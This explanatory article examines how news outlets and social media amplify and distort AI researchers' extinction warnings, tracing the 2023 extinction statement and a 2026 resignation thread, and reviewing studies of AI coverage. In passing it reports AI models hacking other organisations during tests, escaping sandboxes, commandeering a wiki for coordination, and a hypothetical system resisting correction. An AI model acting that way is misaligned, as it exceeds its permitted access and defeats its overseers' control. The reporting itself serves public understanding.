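# How the media amplify and distort AI researchers' warnings of catastrophe

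## What are AI researchers warning about, and how does a warning reach the public?

A catastrophic risk warning is a statement, public or private, by someone with relevant expertise that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from people. Another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned within the decade that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that humans would be unable to stop them, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Since 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies have issued similar warnings. Newspapers, broadcasters and social media have carried their words to millions of people, usually after someone else has shortened or retitled them.

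### What the warnings claim

Most warnings concern either loss of control or misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. For that to happen, the systems would need to be able to undermine human oversight, be inclined to do so, and have the opportunity, for example through access to cloud computing or an energy grid.

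Hardly anyone would set out to build this tendency, but it can arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Going to the coin and going to the spot had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go to the spot. The mistake is harmless in this experiment, but the worry is that a far more capable system could pick up a wrong goal in the same way and resist correction because correction would interfere with that goal.

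A hostile state or criminal group could misuse a capable AI system even if the system does what it is told. ABC News gives the example of someone creating and spreading a disease that kills most of the world's population.

Extinction is the most extreme outcome of both dangers. Researchers also speak of existential risk, a slightly broader term that covers human extinction and any other permanent, severe loss of humanity's future. It would include a world in which people survived under the lasting rule of machines.

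People still disagree about how close any of this is, and the evidence keeps changing. Bengio and colleagues, using research published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations during testing. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails in those tests. The break-ins fall well short of the definition above, but they were real incidents rather than hypothetical ones.

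### Who gives the warnings, and who disputes them

Two public statements in the spring of 2023 set the pattern for later warnings. In March the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has since gathered 31,810 signatures, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that task alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

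More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), a New York Times story published the same day. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio head the list; both won the Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. These companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed.

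The heads of frontier labs continue to issue warnings. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI agents acting as a swarm might be able to seize the internet in six to twelve months unless companies spent longer on safeguards, ABC News reported. People repeating this warning can easily drop the "might", the time frame and the condition about safeguards.

Experts who reject the warnings tend to argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Only about a tenth of the people Field approached replied, so the survey is better evidence that the two views exist than of how many experts hold each.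 In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation answers, "Our survey suggests not". The UCL team asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, but a researcher could worry most about a more immediate problem and still think extinction possible.

The shorthand for this disagreement is p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 per cent, and LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. People often quote the number without its time span or conditions, which makes it ambiguous. Suppose a researcher sees a 50 per cent chance that anyone builds human-level AI this century, and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if someone does. The researcher can truthfully answer "20 per cent" or "10 per cent",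 depending on whether the question assumes human-level AI. Even scholars use the term loosely. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) applies it to the median answer in a survey of machine-learning researchers, which describes a group rather than one person and assumes that human-level AI arrives. Mostly insiders used the term until September 2026, when, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate such odds.

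### One sentence on its way to the public

A warning may pass through a press office or social media account, a reporter, a headline writer, a broadcast producer, and the people who share it before it reaches a reader. The May 2023 statement can be traced through most of these stages. This single case can show that a warning can change at these stages, but not how often each change happens.

The warning began losing detail before any journalist saw it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree about the particular risks or about what to do. Hendrycks said that a long list of remedies "dilutes the message". The sentence therefore gives no probability, date, cause or remedy. A professor who put the chance of extinction at one per cent over a century could sign it, and so could an engineer who expected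 the end within ten years. The pause letter was more specific, naming a remedy and a threshold, and few people at the leading labs signed it. The sentence probably attracted its longer list of famous names partly because it was vague.

The headline of the Center for AI Safety's own *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) puts the "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the risk. The statement's signatories had said that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside nuclear war, and a risk can deserve priority because it carries a small chance of an enormous loss, or because hardly anyone is working on it. The release prints the full sentence directly below the headline, so a careful reporter could see the difference. It also adds material that the statement lacks, including a poll, a comparison with the early atomic scientists and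 a reminder that AI's present harms need attention too.

Some researchers bypass the press office and post their warnings to the public themselves. Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, did this in September 2026 with a post that passed 150 million views in two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026). Such posts reach readers in the researcher's own words, but no editor has asked for the evidence behind them.

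Reporters can change a warning by adding hedges, detail or stronger language. Roose opened by saying that AI "might one day" threaten humanity's existence, a hedge about time that the statement lacks. He also reported sceptics' views and noted that researchers sometimes stop short of explaining how a disaster would happen. Yet his opening sentence also put the risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars, which is close to the press office's version. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity*, passed on a list of possible causes, including bioweapons, that Hendrycks had emailed to CBS. The list restored some of the detail missing from the 22-word statement. Follow-up questions can also produce stronger claims. *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, from Australia's ABC, quotes an email in which Hendrycks wrote that AI "poses serious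 risks of human extinction". That was his own view and went further than the statement, but a hurried reader could easily attribute it to everyone who signed. The reporter also added the claim that AI's creators were "screaming in unison".

Headlines have the least room, and an editor often writes them without the reporter. In the headline on Roose's story, "might one day" became "Poses". This is a small change, since a risk is still only a possibility, but it loses the sense that the danger lies in the future. Bova's headline includes the word "Terrifying", so readers learn how they should feel before they know what anyone said. Headlines also changed how the speakers were described. The press release had credited "Top AI Scientists", but the Times called them "Industry Leaders", and the German broadcaster DW called them executives in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023),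 although two university professors head the list. This matters because readers may take a warning from scientists as a finding, but have reason to wonder what the speakers are selling if they are described as executives.

Television and online video leave even less room for detail. *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (Zahn, 2023), an ABC News article, came with a clip of one minute and 13 seconds. At an ordinary speaking pace, that is fewer than 200 words, enough to read the statement aloud and name a few signatories, but not to say much about how extinction might happen or who disagrees. A clip also adds faces and tone of voice, which can convey alarm or doubt that a transcript would not show. In the article's text, the statement's "extinction" became "mass extinction".

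The last step is when people pass the warning on. Coxon had written that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. When the warning reached a group chat of reporters who do not cover technology, one of them asked Forlini for thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse", describing as imminent what Coxon had called possible. People who reshare a claim can also correct it or attach the original text, but the short version takes less effort to send.

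### Amplification, distortion and fidelity

Amplification and distortion both happen as warnings travel to the public, and people who complain about "the media" often confuse them. Amplification is an increase in how many people encounter a warning and how often, whether or not its content changes. Distortion is a difference between what the researcher claimed and what the audience thinks the researcher claimed.

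Either can occur without the other. DW printed the 2023 statement whole, told its readers that this was all of it, and mentioned that a longer preamble about other AI risks came with it. Its headline changed who was speaking and left the claim alone. An international broadcaster thus carried the warning to a new audience with the wording intact, which is amplification with little or no distortion. (Strictly, the test is what readers took away, and a full quotation only improves the odds.)

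A warning can also be distorted with almost no amplification. The headline of the Daily AI Bites blog post *THE ALARM BELLS ARE DEAFENING* claims that more than 100 experts "Confirm" that humanity is "Already Past The Point of No Return". It is referring to the experts behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio and colleagues wrote that opinion on the likelihood of losing control varies greatly and that some experts find it implausible. Even if only a dozen people ever saw the post, any who believed it would be badly wrong about the report.

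Distortion can also run towards calm, as when a reader takes a considered warning for science fiction or a sales pitch.

A third term, fidelity, is the share of the people reached who come away with the claim that the researcher made. Fidelity alone doesn't determine which coverage does more good. In an invented example, a television item that reaches a million people with a fidelity of 10 per cent leaves 100,000 of them correctly informed and 900,000 with some other idea. A long article that reaches 10,000 people with a fidelity of 90 per cent informs 9,000 and misleads 1,000. Whether the television item did more good depends on what the 900,000 now believe and what they do about it.

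### Routes around the press

Researchers can also take a warning to an official channel, meaning a body with public authority such as a regulator, a legislator or a statutory whistleblower office. Roose recounted that in May 2023, before the one-sentence statement appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met President Biden to discuss regulation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Altman's testimony was public, so a warning made through an official channel can also reach the public.

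A researcher who believes AI research could cause a catastrophe has to decide whom to tell. The press reaches a very large audience, but journalists and editors choose the words, the headline and the angle. An official may have time to hear the caveats and the power to act on the warning, but may also do nothing, and the public may never learn of the warning.

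## Why do some warnings reach millions of people and others almost no one?

A researcher who goes public has little control over how many people notice. Since 2023, several people have left frontier labs and warned about where AI is heading, and most of their warnings faded within days. Jacob Coxon's warning, in September 2026, reached prime-time television within about a day. Commentators offered several explanations that week, some of which can be checked against the earlier warnings.

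### The Coxon thread

Coxon, then 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. He had spent about four months at Anthropic after a longer period at OpenAI. On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. In the first, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the third, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

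The Wall Street Journal had the story first. Its reporter Amrith Ramkumar had spoken to Coxon beforehand, and the article came out 18 minutes before the thread, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026). Timing like this usually means an embargo, in which a source gives a reporter the story early and the reporter holds it until an agreed hour. The Greek newspaper To Vima also carried the article, and other newsrooms could then cite an established newspaper as well as posts by someone few of their readers had heard of.

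Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon's third post 83 minutes after it appeared. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, its research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects his reply and those of other insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account. Marks added that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

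The first post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and 169 million by the morning of 13 September, by paddo's count. About two-thirds of those views therefore came by the end of the first full day, when television was only starting to cover the story. Coxon spoke to CNN's Anderson Cooper that Wednesday night, and Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight the same day that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. By Friday the story had reached entertainment news, in TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026). Broadcasters took the warning to people who don't use X, but their coverage began too late to explain why the post spread so widely there.

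### Earlier warnings that travelled less far

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with earlier departures. The table also includes paddo's later count for Coxon.

| Departure | Date | Views of the post on X | Period counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | May 2023 | No comparable figure; he spoke to the New York Times | – |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not given |
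| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million | First 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | 169 million | First five days |

Coxon's post had roughly 28 times as many views as Leike's. It is harder to compare with Sharma's, because Sharma's view count covers only the first two days and Coxon's covers a longer period, but Coxon's post had already passed 100 million views within two days.

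Coxon's post named the victims, the cause and a date, so readers needed no background to follow it. Leike's post was different, although Lichtenberg calls the two "nearly identical". Leike complained about a company's priorities, writing that OpenAI's safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and readers had to work out for themselves why that might matter. Sharma wrote that the "world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* described his letter as cryptic, and *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First* reports that it ended with a poem by William Stafford.

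Plain wording probably helped a good deal, but it can't be the whole explanation. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 also warned bluntly of extinction, and its signatories were credible and far better known, but it didn't produce the public reaction that came with Coxon three years later.

### What had changed by September 2026

Wired asked Coxon why his warning had drawn wide attention when so many similar ones had not. "I think it's basically a question of timing," he answered, pointing to recent cases of AI models escaping from sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where companies test them. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* quotes the exchange.

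Coxon could refer to events that people had just read about in the news, whereas Hinton, in May 2023, had asked them to imagine machines slipping out of control. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July were only weeks old. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) counted three major incidents. One of them, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving their tasks, had become public only days before Coxon posted. On the Sunday before the thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" in a blog post.

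Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, gives a similar but more detailed explanation. He argues that people had been issuing warnings for years, but the public wasn't receptive. In his view, that changed because of the escapes and impressive results such as OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. People outside the industry began to think that they should pay attention to AI. After that, he says, "fear sells", because it is the simplest story and the hardest to look away from.

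Americans had also turned against the data centres that AI runs on, mostly because of electricity bills and the strain on local resources, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described AI as a central issue in the November midterm elections. Lichtenberg thinks this gave Coxon an audience that Hinton and Leike never had, since hardly anyone was tracking opposition to data centres in 2023 and 2024. This may be right, but the only evidence is that the two things happened in the same year. Someone who objects to a higher electricity bill has no particular reason to believe warnings of extinction. The theory would be stronger if people living near contested data centres had shared the thread more than others did, but Lichtenberg offers no such evidence.

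According to paddo, the important difference was that Coxon's colleagues confirmed his story. The former employers of people who left earlier had stayed silent, but the most senior people who responded to Coxon agreed with him, and one gave a number. The view counts give this some support. When Zeteo recorded them, Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views and the post it endorsed had 24.1 million. X displays the original post beneath a reply of this kind, so a great many people must have seen Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade together with an Anthropic manager's agreement.

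It is less clear that the confirmation caused the reach. Busy people reply to posts that are already spreading, so Hubinger may have answered because the thread was taking off. An hour-by-hour count of views would help show which came first. If views were climbing steeply before his reply, the colleagues added to the reach of a thread that was already spreading.

The money Coxon gave up by leaving is a weaker explanation for his warning's reach. He resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company for money. But he told Axios about this on Wednesday, and his warning already had 115 million views by the time the article reporting it came out.

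Some critics suspected that the thread was part of a campaign. Besides the newspaper exclusive, three AI policy accounts reposted the thread with comments within 15 minutes, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon told safety groups in advance and asked them to share the thread, but he considers this normal and thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, knew how far it would spread. Hinton's warning in 2023 also had newspaper coverage, in the New York Times. Such preparation gets a warning its first few thousand readers, but many people prepare their announcements the same way without reaching 100 million.

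Two other cases cast doubt on all of these explanations. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter to ask the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. (Nolan gives more than 1,300, perhaps because people kept signing.) The timing was good, because two OpenAI models had recently escaped and opposition to data centres was already high. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, were more numerous and more senior than the insiders who backed Coxon. Yet Lichtenberg lists the letter among the episodes that drew a much smaller response. The letter didn't centre on one person's story, and none of its sentences was as stark as Coxon's.

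The other case is an essay in which the entrepreneur Matt Shumer compared the state of AI to the eve of the pandemic. Rude Vulture's *Joe Rogan Laughs Off The AI Executive That Quit* reports that the essay drew 56 million views at around the time Sharma's letter drew one million. Shumer had not resigned from a lab, and the summer's escapes had not happened yet, so an alarming post about AI could evidently reach tens of millions of people without most of Coxon's advantages.

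These comparisons point most strongly to timing and plain wording, and the colleagues' support is probably the third factor. But there are only a handful of cases, and they differ in many ways at once. Luck could explain much of the remaining difference, including which large accounts happened to be online that evening and how X's ranking system treated the first few hundred reposts.

### The social amplification of risk

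Researchers who study other dangers have been asking since the 1980s why public alarm about a risk so often differs from experts' views of it. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed an answer they called the social amplification of risk. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where a signal passes through a series of devices that each make it stronger or weaker.

The process starts with an event, such as an accident, or with a report of a danger. Scientists, reporters, officials, campaigners and friends pick up some of the information, interpret it and pass on their own versions. Kasperson and colleagues call these people and organisations "amplification stations". People who receive a version judge it by rules of thumb, their values and what others in their group think. Then they protest, stop buying something or demand a law. The consequences become news themselves and can spread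 to other companies and industries. Kasperson and colleagues use "amplification" to cover weakening or distorting a signal as well as strengthening it.

Much of the Coxon case fits this theory. The test escapes had done limited damage, but in this theory a small accident can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign of worse to come, especially with a technology they don't understand. The stations are also easy to identify, and one of them, Axios, explained its choice. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), its editors told readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". They published them anyway because they thought members of Congress ought to know what the makers of AI believed, and added that nobody was describing an imminent threat. Publishing the warnings strengthened the signal, but the editors also put a hedge back in. Ripples followed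 within days as politicians responded, and there could be more, since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public and would have to tell investors about the risks.

Kasperson and colleagues expected open disputes between experts to increase alarm, because disputes leave the public unsure whether anyone understands the danger. Coxon's case fits this badly, since agreement from other experts seems to have increased alarm more than disputes did.

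A bigger problem is that the theory would have fitted almost any outcome. If people had stopped sharing the thread after a day, one could have said that the stations weakened the signal. Coxon could not have used the theory on 7 September to predict whether the thread would get one million views or 169 million. It is still a good list of places to look, and a useful reminder that a warning's fate depends on many people besides the one who gives it.

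### Availability cascades

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described a more specific mechanism in 1999, the availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When someone voices a fear in public, others recall it more easily and so find it a little more plausible. Some of them repeat it, which makes it even easier for others to recall, and belief can keep growing without any new evidence.

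Kuran and Sunstein identified two further reasons why people join in. Some have little information of their own and reasonably take other people's opinions as a guide. Others care about their reputation, so they voice a view when it becomes respectable and keep quiet when speaking would damage their standing. Activists can try to start a cascade by keeping a danger in the news, whether out of sincere worry or for their own ends.

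An invented example shows how far copying can mislead a crowd. People take turns saying whether a claim is true, and they start with no reason to lean either way. Each has a private hunch that is right two times out of three, and each has heard every earlier answer. If the first two people say "true", the third should also say "true", even with a hunch that the claim is false, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after the third person is in the same position, so even the thousandth "true" adds no evidence to the first two.

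Both of the first two people will be right with a probability of 4/9 and wrong with a probability of 1/9. If they disagree, their answers cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The chance that the crowd ends up united behind the wrong answer is then

(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5,

however many people join. If a thousand people had instead written down their hunches in private, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

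Like the later speakers, most people who saw Coxon's thread couldn't assess the claim themselves, and he gave them little evidence. A writer for Fortune (2026) complained that he "neglects to share screenshots, emails, or specific examples" of companies ignoring signs of danger. But readers could see that millions of others were taking the claim seriously.

Hubinger and Marks, by contrast, work on the problem and had their own reasons for what they wrote, so their replies did add information, but only about what people at the labs believe. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal estimate rather than a measurement. Agreement among nine insiders is also weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be, because they read the same papers and talk to one another every day. Lambert, who rejects the extinction forecasts, thinks that life inside the labs distorts people's judgement of technical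 progress. That is one observer's impression, but such a shared influence would make a group's agreement less informative than it looks.

The point about reputation matches Coxon's own claim that senior people "express fear privately" and tone it down for the press. If so, his post made it safer for them to speak publicly, and each colleague who did so made it safer for the next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a "preference cascade" for this reason, as paddo notes. The speed of the replies supports this reading. But many insiders had already signed the July letter, so the fear was already largely public.

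In Kuran and Sunstein's account, the claim that starts a cascade can be true or false. A cascade can spread a correct warning about a contaminated well or a baseless rumour about one, and it will look much the same from outside. As Lichtenberg points out, the size of Coxon's audience is therefore no evidence that he is right. Sharma's small audience is no evidence of error either. Readers have to judge both warnings by the reasons behind them.

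### What a view count measures

The day after the thread, the Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). The figure was for views, not people. X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so the same user can be counted several times, for instance when a friend shares a post the user has already scrolled past. If each user saw the first post three times on average (an invented figure), its 169 million views would mean about 56 million people.

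Many of those people will not have read it, because a post counts as viewed even if the user scrolls past without stopping. By 13 September the first post had 790,000 likes, about one for every 214 views, and 164,000 reposts, about one for every thousand. Likes and reposts require the user to act, but they don't show how many people took the post in, because many read without pressing a button.

The first post also leaves out most of the warning. Coxon wrote there about a race and about gambling with lives, but didn't say until the third post that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. When Zeteo recorded 24.1 million views for the third post, the first had well over 100 million. If each person viewed the third post three times, the central claim would have appeared on the screens of about eight million people in Coxon's own words. Others saw or heard it in Hubinger's reply, on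 television or in a headline.

The count also leaves out everyone who heard about Coxon from CNN, a newspaper or a colleague, so the warning's total audience could be larger. Those people may well outnumber the ones who read the thread, and what they learned depended on how someone else retold it. TMZ, for example, told readers in its headline that a researcher had revealed when "robots" could wipe out the human race. Coxon's posts were about what people in the industry believe AI could do, not about robots.

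## Does the press exaggerate AI risk, play it down or mostly write about something else?

Coxon's week was unusual for AI coverage. Researchers who have sorted thousands of AI stories find that journalists write far more about jobs, fraud, elections and privacy than about extinction or loss of control. Talk of danger in general became more common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but this category is much broader than catastrophe.

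### Two opposite complaints

Some critics say the press spreads doom. Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023) mocked a TIME cover story for warning that AIs able to improve themselves "could potentially wipe out humanity". Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that computer scientists had complained in private about reporters obsessed with "killer robots".

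Others, including Nielsen, say the press repeats corporate optimism. In their view, reporters take their stories from company announcements and believe too much of what companies say about their products.

People have used the same study to argue that the press exaggerates AI risk and that it mostly writes about industry. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen and colleagues, including Nielsen, published a study of 760 British articles about AI. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, cite it as evidence that journalists preferred sensational threats to the world's existence over more urgent dangers. Nielsen stresses that nearly 60 per cent of the articles dealt with industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Both readings can be right, because a reporter who accepts a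 company's claims about how powerful its product is may write either an excited story or a frightened one.

### How often existential risk comes up

Researchers test such complaints with content analysis. They collect a large set of articles, write rules for sorting them, apply the rules to every article and count the results. Usually two people sort some of the same articles separately, to check that the results don't depend on who applies the rules.

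*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by 168 outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, found 16,312 articles that described at least one harm, summarised each harm in a sentence and sorted the summaries into types. Two of the researchers had developed the types by sorting 1,060 summaries by hand. The table gives the results for the six types that the model could recognise well enough. An article that mentions several types of harm counts in several rows.

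| Type of harm | Examples | Share of articles about harms |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of human contact | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, help with making weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

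Existential risk therefore appeared in about 1,180 articles, which is 7 per cent of the articles about harms but less than 3 per cent of all the articles about AI. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the press is more concerned with harms people can already see than with what public figures say about superintelligence.

The figure is approximate. The researchers kept a category if the model found at least 70 per cent of the examples that people had put in it. If the model missed 30 per cent of the articles on existential risk, their true share of all AI articles would be about 4 per cent, though the model will also have included some articles by mistake, which would make the true share lower. The figure also leaves out some warnings of mass death, because an article about a chatbot that helps someone build a biological weapon would count under content safety.

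The share of articles about harms that mentioned existential risk varied by region and politics, though not by much. It was 9 per cent in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7 per cent in North America and lowest in Africa. It was 9.1 per cent in outlets that a media-rating website classes as right-biased and 6.8 per cent in those it classes as left-biased.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers compared coverage by political bias in 7,893 articles from 69 US outlets. This time their list of risks had no separate entry for extinction, which they grouped with other safety problems and technical failures. In that category, right-biased outlets concentrated on AI that might annihilate humankind or escape control, while left-biased outlets wrote about unreliable systems, such as chatbots whose guardrails break easily. But right-biased outlets wrote most often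 about misuse, which appeared in 43 per cent of their articles. A typical fear was that the government would make AI "woke". Columbia Journalism Review found the same worry on television in 2023, when a Fox News host called ChatGPT a "woke superweapon". A reader of these outlets could see a lot of alarm about AI but rarely a warning of catastrophe.

Narrower studies of American newspapers fit this picture. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, which covers long-established US media, lists existential risk as one of five recurring fears, alongside disinformation, job losses, biased algorithms and environmental harm. *Framing Generative AI* (2026), an analysis of the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, found that social and economic effects came up most often.

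The theme is also older than ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) recounts that Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of New York Times coverage and found growing concern about loss of control. In June 2023, a blogger at the University of Nottingham searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". The search found just over 2,000 in English since 2005, or about nine a month, with a clear rise from around 2017. It would have missed articles that used only the word "extinction".

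### What changed after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, the Daily Mail, Fox News and the Times of India.

Their method comes from linguistics, where a "semantic frame" is the kind of situation a word calls to mind. The word "warning", for instance, calls to mind a speaker warning someone about something. (This is narrower than a frame in the sense of a story's angle.) Software labelled the frames in all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and the researchers picked out the frames about danger.

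The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Warnings grew fastest, to as much as three times their earlier share of the frames. But the software counted warnings of every kind, and one example Ryazanov and colleagues give is of artists warning against using AI-generated images.

The number of articles grew much faster than the share that mentioned danger. The sample contains about 132 articles a month before the launch and 842 a month after. Multiplying by the two percentages gives roughly 50 articles a month with danger language before the launch and 377 after. If the share had stayed at 37.7 per cent, there would still have been about 317, so most of the increase came from the growth in AI coverage overall.

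Two readers also went through 400 sentences with danger frames by hand, half from each period. Both judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as fraud. The share about vague or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. Someone who reads about "the risks of AI" with no further detail can't tell whether the writer means exam cheating or human extinction.

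Headlines from the same months look more alarming. Roe and Perkins sorted 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 by theme and put 37 per cent under "impending danger". Another 26 per cent explained what AI was or announced a product, 13 per cent described something useful that AI could do, and 11 per cent concerned its failures or misuse. The danger theme appeared in broadsheets as well as tabloids, making up 47 per cent of headlines in the Times and 29 per cent in the Daily Mail, although the Mail supplied only about 30 headlines.

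"Impending danger" is a wide category, however. The headlines that Roe and Perkins quote to illustrate it include "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk" and one reporting Elon Musk's warning of "annihilation". Since they counted these together, their 37 per cent is a poor measure of how often British headlines mentioned extinction.

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) tried to measure how far headlines present AI as an alien force that acts by itself and that nobody understands. They scored 1,682 headlines published between June 2022 and May 2023 by ten newspapers in the US, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. A headline's "AI anxiety" score rose if, for example, AI was the subject of the sentence, the verb was one normally used of people, or the wording was typical of clickbait.

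The average score rose by about 11 per cent after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 7 per cent in the five national papers and rose by 61 per cent in the five regional papers. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional newsrooms rushed into a subject they didn't know well. This is plausible, but the 61 per cent probably overstates how much any one paper changed. The rises they report for four of the regional papers range from 16 to 59 per cent. La Voz de Galicia, which had the lowest score of the ten papers, printed 79 of the 273 headlines before ChatGPT and only doubled its output afterwards. The Manchester Evening News, which had the highest score, printed 27 times as many as before. Its larger share of the headlines would have raised the regional average even if neither paper had changed its style.

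Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones both before and after the launch, although the gap narrowed.

### The evidence for corporate optimism

Most of the evidence that the press is too friendly to AI companies predates ChatGPT. Besides the 2018 British study, Nielsen cites Canadian research that found few critical voices in established media, and a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 published studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

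The most detailed study of this is Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen's *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), which covers 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, dating from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students sorted the articles and found that 46 per cent dwelt mainly on AI's benefits and 37 per cent mainly on its drawbacks. Few used the language of revolution and breakthrough, and more complained that AI had fallen short of its promises. Over half mentioned technical limitations, but only a few mentioned a threat to humanity, and just five mentioned mass unemployment.

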